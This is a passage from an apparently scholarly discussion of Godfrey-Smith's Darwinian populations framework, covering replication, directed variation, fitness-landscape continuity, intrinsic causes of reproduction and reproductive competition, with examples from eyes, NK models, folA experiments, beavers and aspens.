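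Queller accepts this conclusion but wonders why Dawkins could not have counted organisms as "loose but good-enough replicators". Godfrey-Smith replies that replicators in Dawkins's theory persist through their copies. An asexual offspring could be seen as a continuation of its parent, but a sexual offspring combines two different parents and does not simply continue either.

The counterexample does not address the argument from complexity, because a slight rise in average height is not a complex adaptation. Sterelny restates that argument as the *Williams-Dawkins conjecture*, after the biologist George Williams and Dawkins. According to this conjecture, rich evolutionary potential depends on high-fidelity inheritance, and every actual or feasible case of high-fidelity inheritance depends directly or indirectly on replication. The dependence would be indirect if, for example, people accurately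 copied one another's practices using mental abilities that evolved through genetic replication.

Eigen's threshold supports the claim about fidelity, at least when inheritance works through sequences of separate sites. It provides no evidence that high fidelity requires replication, because the calculation is the same whatever makes q high. Sterelny defends replication by arguing that it needs simpler machinery. Template copying uses the structure itself as input, whereas Godfrey-Smith's imaginary organism would also need molecular machines to turn folded proteins back into a linear order of amino acids before rebuilding the DNA.

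Godfrey-Smith agrees that such an organism is probably biochemically impossible. In 2000 he reported Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's cautious argument that only template copying of nucleic acids could reliably transmit an open-ended range of states in a biological system. His disagreement with Sterelny is therefore more about whether a general account of selection should mention replication than about how life works.

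Sterelny suggests that Godfrey-Smith could stipulate that high values of H depend on high-fidelity replication. It would be better to leave H neutral about mechanism, because researchers can measure how well offspring resemble their parents without knowing the cause, and then investigate whether replication was responsible. A stipulation would make the conjecture true by definition, so no discovery could count against it.

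The conjecture also leaves the origin of replication unexplained. Accurate copying seems to need complex machinery, which itself seems to need accurate copying to evolve. Sterelny calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, and in correspondence with Godfrey-Smith he denied that evolution needed replicators in its early stages. In *Selection without replicators*, Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave describe genes as having evolved from long-lived molecules that interacted with many others before there were replicators. If they are right, a crude form of selection came before accurate copying, in populations that would have scored low on H.

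### Bourrat's case for perfect inheritance

Bourrat accepts that selection can contribute to change when inheritance is imperfect. He asks what inheritance must be like if selection is the only process changing the population. He calls this viewpoint the *pure* perspective. On the *contextual* perspective, which he attributes to Godfrey-Smith, selection may operate alongside mutation, drift and migration.

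Bourrat argues that inheritance must be perfect on the pure perspective. Selection changes a population through differences in reproduction among existing variants. An offspring that differs from its parent in an inherited property adds a new variant, and producing new variants is mutation, a separate process. Imperfect inheritance therefore always involves mutation.

If the two parents of heights 2 and 4 had passed on their heights exactly, their six offspring would have had a mean height of 3.33. The actual mean was 3.38, and the extra 0.05 came from differences between offspring and their parents rather than from reproductive differences.

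The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because Bourrat thinks a description of selection always depends on how finely one describes the organisms. A parent and offspring whose heights differ by a millimetre may be identical if the only categories are "tall" and "short", but not if height is measured in millimetres.

Bourrat's conclusion also follows largely from defining pure selection as selection without mutation. That definition helps in deciding how much of a change to attribute to selection, but it does not imply that perfect inheritance makes a population more Darwinian. The 100 perfectly copying types fit the definition until one type takes over, after which the population can't evolve further. Bourrat himself says that complex adaptations require new variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes selection as one contributor to Darwin's process from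 selection in a "capacious" sense that covers the whole cycle. Since a paradigm population needs the whole cycle, perfect inheritance is at most a requirement for selection acting alone.

### Directed variation

Biologists often call mutations random, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Mutations can be random in this sense without all being equally likely. Variation is *directed* if it is biased towards improvements before selection acts on it. A plant scientist who edits a gene to help a crop resist disease produces directed variation, and so may a language model that proposes changes to a program.

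Some statements of natural selection, including one by Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin in 1999, require variation to be random. A critic quoted in *Darwinian evolution for culture* (2009) uses a similar idea to object that cultural changes, unlike biological ones, are directed at particular problems. Godfrey-Smith omits the requirement in his 2007 paper. Directed variants can still differ in how much they reproduce and can pass on those differences, so selection can act on them. But he adds that selection may then matter less as an explanation.

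The Price equation can show how much of a change selection accounts for. Suppose that tall plants have more offspring in two populations, and that mean height rises by 3 cm in one generation in both. In one population, offspring match their parents on average, so the selection term is 3 cm and the transmission term is zero. In the other, tall plants have a smaller advantage but offspring are on average 2 cm taller than their parents, so selection contributes 1 cm and transmission 2 cm. Selection occurs in both populations, but it accounts for only a third of the change in the second.

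Directed variation weakens origin explanations in particular. When variation is undirected, selection preserves and spreads rare improvements, so later mutations are more likely to build on them. If new variants already contain most of the improvement, whatever directed them is the main explanation of its origin, and selection is closer to the sieve that de Vries described. Selection may still explain the improvement indirectly, for example if it produced the brains of the scientists who edit crops.

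None of the five features in Godfrey-Smith's list, including V, reflects whether new differences tend to be useful. H can be misleading, because an offspring that improves on its parent reduces the resemblance between them just as a defective one does. Eigen's threshold assumes that errors almost never restore the fittest sequence or improve on it. If errors were usually improvements, a population could keep adapting at a level of fidelity that would otherwise be disastrous.

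Researchers could score how directed variation is by comparing the proportion of new variants that are fitter than their parents with the proportion among random changes of similar size. This score would not have to depend on what the population eventually evolves. If only one in a thousand random changes improves fitness, but one in ten of the variants that actually arise improves it, the variation is strongly directed.

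Dennett has used a Darwinian space with a related dimension. In a passage quoted in *Panmemetics?* (2019), the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes one corner of it as "intelligent design", where the process is top-down, foresighted and directed. A process can have some of these features without the others. The commentary in *Dennett on de-Darwinizing of culture* (2015) observes that people create every song deliberately, but a song's success depends on a collective process largely independent of the songwriters' intentions. Deliberate changes are directed in the relevant sense only if they tend to reproduce better. A songwriter who aims at beauty may be no better than chance at writing songs that other people repeat.

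O'Connor warns that adding too many axes would remove the simplicity that makes the space useful. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, objects to treating natural selection as a process in which nearly every interesting parameter can vary, because this sometimes makes it hard to tell what the theory implies about the world.

The direction of variation still merits a separate axis when populations differ greatly in it. Smooth fitness landscapes and faithful inheritance help selection build adaptations, whereas directed variation can increase adaptation while reducing selection's role. Without this axis, a population could be placed in the paradigm corner even though something other than selection had produced most of its adaptations.

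## Continuity of the fitness landscape

When continuity (C) is very low, a small change in a trait can cause a large change in fitness. A successful parent's mutant offspring may be far worse or far better than the parent, and the parent's success does not help predict which. Selection therefore cannot produce much adaptation, even with faithful inheritance and plenty of new variants. On a continuous landscape, forms similar to a good one are mostly good too. Once selection has made a good form common, most new variants arise close to it, and some have a fair chance of being slightly better.

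Biologists more often discuss *ruggedness*, which they usually measure by the number of peaks, or forms fitter than any form one mutation away. Burian takes C to mirror ruggedness roughly, but the two don't always correspond. A population can get stuck on the lowest of a range of gentle hills even though the landscape is continuous, and selection can climb a staircase of tall steps to the top despite the lack of continuity.

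### From a light-sensitive patch to an eye

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long a continuous climb to a complex organ might take. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a cup, its opening narrows, and the protein in the opening grows denser until it forms a lens. They divided the transformation into steps of 1% change in a length, width or protein density, and used optics to calculate how much spatial detail the eye could detect along the way. The sequence took 1,829 steps, and detail improved throughout.

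To convert steps into generations, they assumed that each trait had a standard deviation of 1% of its mean, and that selection shifted the average of the breeding parents by only a hundredth of that deviation, or 0.01% of the mean. With a heritability of 0.5, half of this shift reaches the offspring, so a trait changes by 0.005% per generation. The 1,829 steps of 1% compound to a factor of about 80 million, which takes about 364,000 generations at that rate. In a small animal that breeds once a year, the eye would evolve in less than half a million years.

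Nilsson and Pelger's model of eye evolution is theoretical, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out, although it is often called a simulation. It contains no population of competing animals. Nilsson and Pelger calculated the optics and assumed that selection always favours more detail. If better vision helped an animal only once it could recognize the shape of a predator, the fitness landscape would be flat for hundreds of steps and selection would not carry the population across. Living animals make the assumption plausible, since flatworms have simple cup eyes and the nautilus has a pinhole eye without a lens, and both evidently benefit from them.

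### Kauffman's NK model

In the late 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised a model in which a single number controls how continuous the landscape is. It works as follows:

1. A genotype has N sites, each of which is either 0 or 1. There are 2^N genotypes, and each has N neighbours that differ from it at one site.
2. Each site has K other sites that influence it.
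3. A site and its K partners can be in 2^(K+1) combinations of states. The modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each combination, and this is the site's contribution to fitness whenever that combination occurs.
4. The fitness of a genotype is the average of the contributions of its N sites.

A mutation at one site changes the contributions of that site and all the sites it influences, an average of K + 1 contributions. With ten sites and K = 0, a mutation changes one contribution in ten, so it cannot change fitness by more than 0.1. With K = 9, it changes all ten, and the mutant's fitness is independent of its parent's.

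When K = 0, each site has a better state regardless of the others, so the landscape has one peak, where every site is in its better state. A population can correct its sites in any order, and each correction raises fitness.

When K = N − 1, every genotype in effect has a random fitness. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, derive the expected number of peaks. A genotype is a peak if it is the fittest of a group of N + 1, made up of itself and its N neighbours. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). Multiplying by the number of genotypes gives:

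expected number of peaks = 2^N / (N + 1)

For ten sites this gives 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks. For twenty sites it gives nearly 50,000, although the proportion of genotypes that are peaks falls from one in 11 to one in 21. Pahujani and Krug use the formula to settle an old disagreement between Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, worried that populations would get trapped on the many low peaks. Fisher thought peaks would be rare in a space of many dimensions, because a peak has to be better than its neighbours in every direction. On a random landscape both were right, since adding sites makes peaks a smaller proportion of genotypes but increases their number without limit. A similar question arises about the loss surfaces of neural networks.

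The two extremes also differ in how many improvements a population can accumulate. On a random landscape with 1,000 sites, each uphill step roughly halves the share of genotypes that are fitter. After about ten steps, only one genotype in a thousand is fitter, and the population probably has no fitter neighbour. With K = 0, a population that starts from a random genotype can make about 500 improvements. Of the two, only the K = 0 landscape allows the long series of steps that a complex organ requires.

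### Leaving a local peak

Selection continues after a population reaches one of the 93 peaks. Mutants with heritable differences keep appearing, and selection removes them because all ten neighbouring genotypes are less fit. The population still clearly meets the minimal conditions, but it can no longer improve one mutation at a time.

A population stuck on a local peak may escape if two mutations occur together and carry it across the valley, but this is slow. If each site mutates once in a million births, a particular pair will arise together once in 10^12 births, and a population with a billion births per generation would wait about a thousand generations for it. In a small population, drift can make a slightly harmful mutation common, and a second mutation can then build on it. Wright thought that drift and migration were crucial for moving populations between peaks (Srivastava, Bank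 and colleagues 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). The environment can also change so that the population is no longer on a peak.

Some fitness peaks appear only because a model allows too few mutations. If a model gives each of nine sites two possible states, a genotype has nine neighbours. With the four states possible at a DNA site, it has 27, and one of the extra neighbours may be fitter.

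### Measured landscapes

For most of the twentieth century nobody could check which kind of landscape real organisms have. A 2006 experiment, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as seminal, measured resistance for all 32 combinations of five mutations in an antibiotic-resistance gene. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, and resistance increased at every step in only 18 of them.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a much larger landscape, that of folA, an *Escherichia coli* gene encoding an enzyme targeted by the antibiotic trimethoprim. They edited nine DNA positions, which specify three of the enzyme's amino acids, and produced nearly all of the 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions. They grew the bacteria together in trimethoprim and sequenced the gene before and after to measure how well each version multiplied.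 About 93% of the versions did not work. After setting aside versions with no working neighbour, they analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 versions.

This landscape has 514 peaks, about as many as Papkou and colleagues would expect if fitness were random. Of these, 408 are less fit than the ordinary version of the gene, and only 74 (14%) are high. They then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random genotype and moving one mutation at a time until it reached a peak. Of these populations, 76.5% ended on a high peak, after 5.6 mutations on average. In a more realistic simulation where different mutants could compete, 73.1% did.

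The high peaks are easy to reach because many uphill paths lead to them. An average genotype has about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only two to low ones. A typical high peak can be reached by climbing from 69% of the landscape, and a typical low peak from just 28 genotypes. Most successful populations first acquired one of two similar amino acids that the enzyme needs at a particular position, and this change restored the enzyme's function in a single jump. Large differences in fitness between neighbouring genotypes did not prevent adaptation here, because many of the jumps led upwards.

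It is unclear whether selection could build an eye on such a landscape. Six mutations are far fewer than 1,829 steps, and uphill paths get scarcer with distance. Of the shortest paths to a high peak, 86% climb all the way from two mutations away, 21% from five, and only 1% from nine. The experiment also covered only three amino acids of one enzyme in one environment.

Later experiments have found more landscapes with many peaks. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, Westmann and colleagues (2024) studied short DNA sequences that a protein binds to switch off a gene. They found 2,092 peaks among 17,765 sequences, but only 58 of those peaks repressed the gene more strongly than the natural sequence. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks for each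 of three other proteins. These studies measured how strongly a sequence regulates a gene, which may not match how well the organism reproduces.

A study of the virus that causes COVID-19 shows how much the choice of fitness measure can matter. The spike proteins of the original strain and the Omicron BA.1 variant differ by 15 mutations in the region the researchers examined, and binding to human cells did not improve steadily along any of the 15! (about 1.3 trillion) direct paths between them. Omicron still evolved, and according to Pahujani and Krug, the researchers concluded that it had spread by evading immunity, so binding strength was the wrong proxy for fitness.

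Theorists have also become less pessimistic about rugged landscapes. On a random landscape, uphill paths to high peaks usually exist even from distant genotypes. The NK model with many sites and a small K has relatively few peaks, but small groups of interacting sites block nearly all the long paths. Srivastava and colleagues therefore consider ruggedness by itself a poor predictor of whether populations can reach high peaks. Even when a path exists, populations may be unlikely to take it, or it may be too long to finish. Srivastava and colleagues describe a constructed landscape with 120 sites and a single peak, where a population making one improvement per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether similar landscapes occur in nature.

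### O'Connor's objection

These results make it hard to say what a single score for C should measure. O'Connor raised the problem in 2012 with two imaginary populations. One has a landscape that is moderately continuous everywhere. The other's landscape is flat in one half, where changes in traits make no difference to fitness, and rugged in the other. If C is an average over the whole landscape, the two populations can have the same score, although they will evolve very differently.

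Suppose a trait has values from 0 to 20, and offspring differ from their parents by at most one. On one landscape, fitness rises by 0.05 at every step, from 1 to 2. On another, it stays at 1 for ten steps and then alternately rises and falls by 0.1 for the other ten. The average size of the change per step is 0.05 on both. Selection takes a population on the first landscape from 0 to 20 and doubles its fitness. A population that starts at 0 on the second landscape drifts around the flat half and, if it reaches the rugged half, gets stuck at a fitness of 1.1.

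Coarser scores do not help, because both landscapes would presumably count as "medium". O'Connor sees no obvious reason to call one high and the other low, and suggests that telling them apart may take two, four or 20 numbers.

The difficulty goes further than her example. On a third landscape, fitness alternately rises and falls by 0.05 throughout. Every step is the same size as on the first landscape, so even a complete list of step sizes would not distinguish the two, although the first is a single slope and the third has ten peaks. The direction of the steps matters as well as their size, but C as defined covers only size.

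C also depends on how one describes the organisms. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2008), in *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, argue that the grain of description affects what role selection appears to play. Changing one DNA letter in folA can destroy the enzyme it encodes, but fitness in *E. coli* rises almost in proportion to the enzyme's activity. The same bacteria could therefore score low on C if the traits are DNA sequences, because the landscape is very discontinuous, and high if the trait is enzyme activity, because the landscape is smooth.

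O'Connor extends her objection to fidelity, variation and competition. Whether an average is adequate depends on what it is used for. If half of a 1,000-site sequence is copied perfectly and the other half has an error rate of 0.002 per site, the chance of an exact copy is about 37%, the same as with an error rate of 0.001 throughout. The average error rate is therefore enough to apply Eigen's threshold, but not to predict what can evolve, because the perfectly copied half never produces a new variant.

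### What the heuristic reply gives up

Godfrey-Smith replies that the space is a heuristic device and coarse scores will do, because a feature can be important even if no single number measures it well. Queller agrees that the purpose is to supply tools for thinking about selection, though he would welcome measurements. Burian is more hopeful and expects that researchers can refine the crude measures in suitable cases.

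The reply is right that a feature can matter without being easy to measure. We can understand why a population stuck on a low peak has stopped improving without a score for C. But accepting the reply means giving up most of what makes the diagram a space. Without agreed scales, the distance between two populations is meaningless, and we cannot rank a population with high fidelity and low continuity against one with the reverse. This limits any verdict about how Darwinian a process is overall.

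It also weakens the defence against circularity, which was that researchers could score a population before knowing what it would evolve. If they can choose among several summaries of a landscape after seeing the outcome, they can always choose one that fits. More informative measures carry a related risk. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) scores a landscape partly by how many genotypes have an uphill path to the highest peak, which would separate the single slope from the zigzag. Srivastava and colleagues go further and propose a measure based on where evolving populations end up. That measure may be the most useful one for biologists, but if C were defined that way, populations with high C would reach high peaks by definition.

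Comparisons along one axis are least affected by these problems. In the NK model, raising K while holding everything else fixed shows how a loss of continuity affects a population, without requiring an overall score.

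## Dependence of reproduction on intrinsic properties

Even with faithful inheritance and a smooth fitness landscape, selection has little effect on a trait that hardly affects who reproduces. S is the extent to which intrinsic differences between individuals determine who reproduces. An animal's chemical composition is intrinsic, while its location and its being someone's sibling are extrinsic. In the exchange between Dennett and colleagues, Sterelny accepts that H, V and C matter for familiar reasons, but he resists giving intrinsic differences a special role.

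### Lightning and birthplace

In Godfrey-Smith's example of low S, lightning strikes one of two animals that are very similar internally, and the other goes on to have a large family. In Burian's version, they are twins. Nothing about either animal explains why only one reproduced, and the survivor has no special protection against lightning to pass on.

S can also be low without any such accident. Brushtail possums tend to be born near where their parents were born, so they inherit location in the broad sense that they resemble their parents in it. If one area is better than another, possums there leave more offspring, most of whom live there too. Selection can act on location because it varies, affects reproduction and passes from parent to offspring.

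Selection can achieve only limited change this way. The population becomes denser in the good areas and sparser in the bad ones, and then there is little left to change. The possums have moved to better places, but their bodies and behaviour have not improved. Godfrey-Smith wrote in 2009 that if extrinsic features are most of what matters, "other than this physical wandering, not much can happen". He applies the same reasoning to the cells of an animal's body, whose long-term prospects depend largely on where in the embryo they began.

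*Fitness as a Function* defines a cause as accidental if it is random with respect to the differences in genotype under selection, which helps to separate the two cases. Lightning usually meets this definition, but birthplace may not, because relatives tend to share neighbourhoods as well as genes.

### A toy calculation

A simple model shows how the two cases differ. It is only an illustration, not Godfrey-Smith's measure of S. Let an individual's number of offspring be:

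3 + ax + by

Here x is an intrinsic trait, say eyesight, and y is location. Each is +1 if good and −1 if bad, with equal probability and independently of the other. The variance in offspring number is then a² + b², and eyesight contributes a² of it. The intrinsic share is:

a² / (a² + b²)

If a = 1 and b = 2, the share is 1/5. Animals with good eyesight have six offspring in a good place and two in a bad one, while those with poor eyesight have four in a good place and none in a bad one.

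Selection on eyesight is strong even though the share is only 0.2, because animals with good eyesight average four offspring and the others two. Suppose that offspring inherit eyesight exactly but land in random locations. In a large population, the proportion with good eyesight rises from 50% to 67% in one generation and to 80% in the next. Location does not affect this rise, because animals with good and poor eyesight are equally likely to live in good places.

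Luck matters more in a small population. Among N parents, chance typically produces a covariance of about 1/√N between eyesight and location. Selection initially changes average eyesight by a/3, and this chance covariance changes it by about b/(3√N) in either direction. The ratio of luck to selection is therefore b/(a√N). With a = 1 and b = 2, the ratio is 1 for four parents and 0.2 for 100. If the benefit of good eyesight were a hundred times smaller, luck would match selection even among 40,000 parents. The amount of drift thus depends on population size as well as S, and none of the five features measures population size.

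But large numbers do not always remove luck. Bourrat (2016), in *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting*, describes dandelion seeds blowing over an area that is mostly bare rock. Suppose that two equally fit types produce the same number of seeds, but there are only two patches where a plant can grow, each with room for one. Half the time, the same type will occupy both patches and the other will disappear, no matter how many seeds there were.

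The results also change if offspring inherit their parents' location. In the toy model, the proportion living in good places rises from 50% to 83% and then to 93%, if there is room. Once every animal lives in a good place, location no longer varies and the intrinsic share rises to one. Low S due to birthplace can therefore be temporary, whereas lightning can lower S in any generation.

Inherited location can also favour a trait repeatedly, even if the trait itself doesn't help its bearers reproduce. In another of Bourrat's examples, one type of dandelion happens to grow nearer to a river, where there are more good patches, so its seeds land on them more often. He calls the resulting change a *correlated response*. It isn't natural selection in his view, because the plants' own properties did not cause the advantage, but it is too predictable to be drift in the usual sense.

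### Rats, burns and body fat

Sterelny wonders whether "intrinsic" is well defined for traits that depend heavily on the environment during development. A rat's food preferences, for example, depend on its genes, its mother's influence and its early experience. Godfrey-Smith replies that a preference is still intrinsic, because extrinsic causes may affect how heritable it is but do not make it a relation between the rat and something else. This seems right as a point of definition, just as a scar is part of an animal's body even if a thorn caused it.

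The same answer makes lightning harder to classify. Suppose lightning burns an animal without killing it, and the animal has fewer offspring because of the burns. Being burnt is an intrinsic property, so the difference in reproduction would count towards a high S, although lightning is the standard example of low S. Bourrat uses this case against Godfrey-Smith, along with another in which two mammals are equally susceptible to a disease but only one catches it. That animal uses up fat fighting the disease and has fewer offspring as a result. The amount of fat is intrinsic, but the animals differ in it because of luck.

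Bourrat therefore divides intrinsic properties into two kinds. An *intrinsic-invariable* property, such as having a particular gene, stays the same over a specified period and range of environments. An *intrinsic-variable* property, such as being burnt, depends on what happens to the organism. On his account, differences in reproduction count as natural selection only if they are due to differences in intrinsic-invariable properties. If one animal has a gene that predisposes it to escape bushfires and another lacks it, burns on the second animal reflect an intrinsic-invariable difference.

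Besides genes, Bourrat's category includes mitochondria, which cells also pass on, and having two legs, which is invariable under most conditions. Some traits, such as sex in certain fish, change during life because of selection. For these, he treats the whole pattern of development as the invariable property.

However, his test's result for the rats depends awkwardly on the period considered. If two rats differ in their preferences only because their mothers influenced them differently, the preferences are variable over the rats' whole lives, and any effect on reproduction counts as drift. If the period starts after the rats have acquired their preferences, the same effect can count as selection. Bourrat accepts this, and notes in his thesis that even human height changes between morning and evening. The result also depends on how finely one describes a trait, as with his requirement of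 perfect inheritance, and he admits he has no solution to this problem.

Burns from lightning are a bigger problem for a definition of selection than for Godfrey-Smith's space. Offspring do not inherit burns, so selection could not build anything from them even if S were high. But the burns show that the immediate cause of a reproductive difference can be intrinsic even when the explanation is external. The natural fix is to trace the cause back from the burns to the lightning.

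Luck can also be internal, so tracing causes back does not make S a measure of luck. In his thesis, Bourrat considers animals that are alike except for an irrelevant difference in colour, and whose foraging decisions depend on truly random events inside them. Some find more food and have more offspring. He classifies the resulting change as a form of drift, even though it began inside the animals.

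### Courtship displays and nests

Godfrey-Smith finds another of Sterelny's examples more awkward. Great crested grebes, a kind of water bird, perform elaborate courtship displays in pairs. Sterelny thinks neither bird is likely to have a mental template of the whole routine, and that each step by one partner triggers the next step by the other. If so, a male's ability to perform his part is not intrinsic, because it depends on his partner responding correctly.

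Godfrey-Smith responds by describing the trait differently. The male has a set of conditional rules, such as making move 2 when he sees move 1, and the female has a set that fits with his. Together, the two sets produce the display. Godfrey-Smith therefore gives the display a co-evolutionary origin explanation, like the one for the partnership between ants and acacias, and denies that even the male's side of it is a trait of any one bird.

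The comparison with the ants and acacias is imperfect because they belong to separate populations, while male and female grebes belong to the same one and have offspring of both sexes. A male may pass genes for the female's rules to his daughters, although he never uses those rules himself. The display could then have evolved within a single population, which is how Godfrey-Smith defined a direct origin explanation.

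The conditional rules are more useful to him than the comparison, because rules are intrinsic, birds can differ in them, and better rules can lead to more offspring. But the benefit of a rule still depends on the partner. Suppose a bird has 3 + 2xy offspring, where x is its own rule and y its partner's, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A bird has five offspring if the rules match and one if they do not, but neither rule has any effect on average. All the variation comes from the match, so it cannot sensibly be divided into intrinsic and extrinsic shares. In *Evolution is about Populations, but its Causes are about Individuals*, Bourrat makes the related concession that when individuals alter one another's fitness, selection can be a cause at the level of the population and not only of its members.

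Sterelny's doubt about the definition has little force in the case of nests. He suggests that a gerygone, a small songbird, may start with only a rough plan for where to begin and what materials to use, and that the growing nest then guides each further step. Conditional rules fit this case well because the nest has no evolving rules of its own. Courtship is harder, because it shows that S may have no definite value when success depends on a match between individuals.

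### Linked genes

Whether a cause is intrinsic also depends on which individuals one is studying. Queller initially gives genes a high score on S, because their effects influence how often they reproduce. But a gene variant that slightly improves fitness may disappear because it is linked to a harmful variant at a more important site, which is an extrinsic cause.

Queller prefers to treat the harmful neighbour as part of the good variant's environment. He compares the variant to an animal that may be as fit as animals elsewhere but was born in a habitat that contributes few descendants to the wider population. On this view, the variant still makes its own contribution to reproduction and remains subject to selection.

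Godfrey-Smith replies that this weakens Queller's case for treating single DNA sites as Darwinian individuals. Each site is surrounded by a huge number of others, and events at those sites account for many of the differences in how well its variants reproduce. If a harmful gene kills an animal, the cause of death is intrinsic to the animal but extrinsic to every other gene in its body.

The toy model applies here if x stands for one site and y for another. When the sites are on different chromosomes, sexual reproduction keeps recombining their variants, so the effect of being paired with a harmful variant tends to average out, as bad luck does. When the sites are close together, their variants usually pass to offspring together, and the pairing is more like an inherited birthplace. This does not undermine S for populations of organisms, but a score for S is meaningless until one specifies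 what the individuals are.

### Lodges, mounds and the causes of resemblance

Beavers present a more serious challenge to S, because their surroundings are products of selection. In Sterelny's account, some early beavers were fitter than others because their lodges resisted attack better, or because their dams were deeper, more secure or in better places. These advantages are not intrinsic to a beaver. Termites similarly depend on their mounds and on their social relations with other termites. A mound's features are not intrinsic to a termite, even if they are intrinsic to the mound.

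Godfrey-Smith's reply covers the rats and the courtship displays but not the beavers. He could extend it to them by again tracing the cause back a step. If beavers with good lodges have them because they are better builders, an intrinsic difference explains the difference in reproduction. Bourrat's account allows this because it includes properties that intrinsic differences causally determine.

This choice can matter a lot in the toy model. Let x be building skill and y the quality of the lodge, and suppose that skilled builders always have good lodges and unskilled ones bad lodges. With a = 1 and b = 2 as before, skilled beavers have six offspring and unskilled ones none, so the variance is nine. Skill contributes one unit of this variance directly, the lodge contributes four, and the association between them contributes the other four. The intrinsic share is therefore one-ninth if only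 direct effects count as intrinsic, and one if the lodge counts as an effect of skill.

This answer works less well when the builder and the beneficiary are different animals. A young beaver that took over its parents' lodge would benefit from their skill at building, which it might not share, and a termite lives in a mound that many others helped to build. The objection therefore still applies to the claim that rich evolution requires each individual's success to depend mainly on its own intrinsic properties.

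Sterelny distinguishes relations that happen to an organism from those it actively makes and maintains. Researchers on *niche construction*, the process by which organisms change their surroundings, make a similar distinction. *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry* (2022) quotes them emphasizing that organisms change selection pressures in non-random ways.

Sterelny develops an alternative to S from this. He thinks the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic matters for what causes offspring to resemble their parents, not for the traits they share. Organisms usually control conditions inside their bodies better than those outside, so internal causes of resemblance tend to be more reliable. Relational traits can still evolve when organisms manage and protect the relations themselves, as beavers do with their lodges. Sterelny denies that such cases are rare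 or unimportant.

The proposal explains the contrast between possums and beavers. Young possums share their parents' location because they were born nearby, but beavers can build lodges like their parents' because they inherit building behaviour. However, the proposal does not replace S, because parents and offspring could resemble each other perfectly, for entirely intrinsic reasons, in a population where accidents such as lightning strikes determined who reproduced.

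An intrinsic cause of resemblance does not seem essential either. Suppose each generation of beavers slightly repairs the lodge it inherits and leaves the improved lodge to its offspring. Better lodges could then spread and keep improving even if all the beavers were equally skilled, because families with better lodges would leave more offspring to carry on the repairs. The possums' places cannot improve in this way because the possums only choose from a limited set of existing places and do not improve them. Godfrey-Smith's claim that little can happen beyond physical wandering is therefore plausible for places that organisms merely occupy, but not for places they build and pass on.

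## What counts as a population, a member and an offspring

To score a population on Godfrey-Smith's features, we compare its members with one another or with their offspring, so we first have to decide what its members are and which of them are the parents of which.

Quaking aspens show how much depends on these decisions. They reproduce by seed, but their roots also send up new trunks, so what looks like a wood of several hundred trees may be one plant. Suppose one aspen sends up 999 new trunks but none of its seeds survive, while another sends up nine new trunks and two of its seeds grow into new plants. If both trunks and seedlings count as offspring, the first aspen has 999 and the second has 11. If only seedlings count, the first has none and the second has two. The score for H changes too, because new trunks are near copies of the old plant, while seedlings mix the genes of two parents.

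Several biologists have argued that only genetically new individuals count as offspring, so new trunks are growth. The ecologist Daniel Janzen applied this view even to dandelions that produce seeds without sex, treating all the genetically identical plants as scattered parts of one organism. Godfrey-Smith replies that a bacterium that divides without mutating would then only be growing, although bacteria clearly evolve by natural selection. He is willing to count a strawberry plant's runners as offspring if they vary, differ in how many further runners they produce, and pass on their distinctive traits.

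Ferns complicate the measurement of H in another way. A fern's spores grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, which produce the eggs and sperm from which the next ferns grow. A researcher would find almost no resemblance between ferns and the plants that grow from their spores, but a great deal between ferns and the next ferns those plants produce.

### Reproductive competition

α, or reproductive competition, runs from zero to one. It is close to one on a cliff with a fixed number of nesting ledges, where every bird that gets a ledge keeps another bird from breeding. It is close to zero among Lewontin's bacteria in surplus broth.

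If members of one asexual type have three offspring each and members of another have two, then after ten generations of unlimited growth a single founder of the first type will have 59,049 descendants and a single founder of the second will have 1,024. The slower type's share will have fallen from a half to under 2%, but the type will be about a thousand times as numerous. If there were room for only 100 individuals, the same share would be about two individuals, and the type would probably soon disappear. Competition therefore affects whether the fitter type replaces the other, even when the shares change at the same speed.

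α also helps to decide who belongs to a population. In the exchange between Dennett and colleagues, Queller takes it to mean that two lineages are not in the same population if neither could ever displace the other. Sterelny's example is the possums on two hills in Canberra, which meet only occasionally because part of the city lies between them. Whether they form one population or two depends on how much the success of possums on one hill reduces the prospects of those on the other.

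However, defining a population by competition alone would include too much. Herons and crabs that eat the same small fish can reduce each other's reproduction, but biologists don't normally count them as one population. The philosopher John Matthewson, in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015), agrees that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations that can undergo paradigmatic selection, but argues that it isn't enough and adds a version of the geneticist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. Roughly, individuals are exchangeable in Templeton's sense if the descendants of any one of them could eventually make up the whole population. Herons and crabs are not exchangeable, because even if the herons ate all the fish, their descendants could not take over the crabs' way of life.

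Sterelny raises a different problem with α. A tree in a large forest competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but the first tree has almost no effect on one a kilometre away. The forest is therefore a chain or web of competitors with no obvious edge.

A population arranged in a row can have the same average score for α as a well-mixed one, yet evolve much more slowly. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, each extra offspring one member has reduces the others' total by one. If the population is well mixed, each of the other 999 members loses about a thousandth of an offspring. In a long row of trees, the two nearest neighbours lose half an offspring each and the rest lose nothing. The average loss is the same in both cases. A variant with twice as many offspring as its rivals would take over the mixed population in about 20 generations. If seeds in the row land only next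 to their parent, a variant that starts in the middle would take at least 500.

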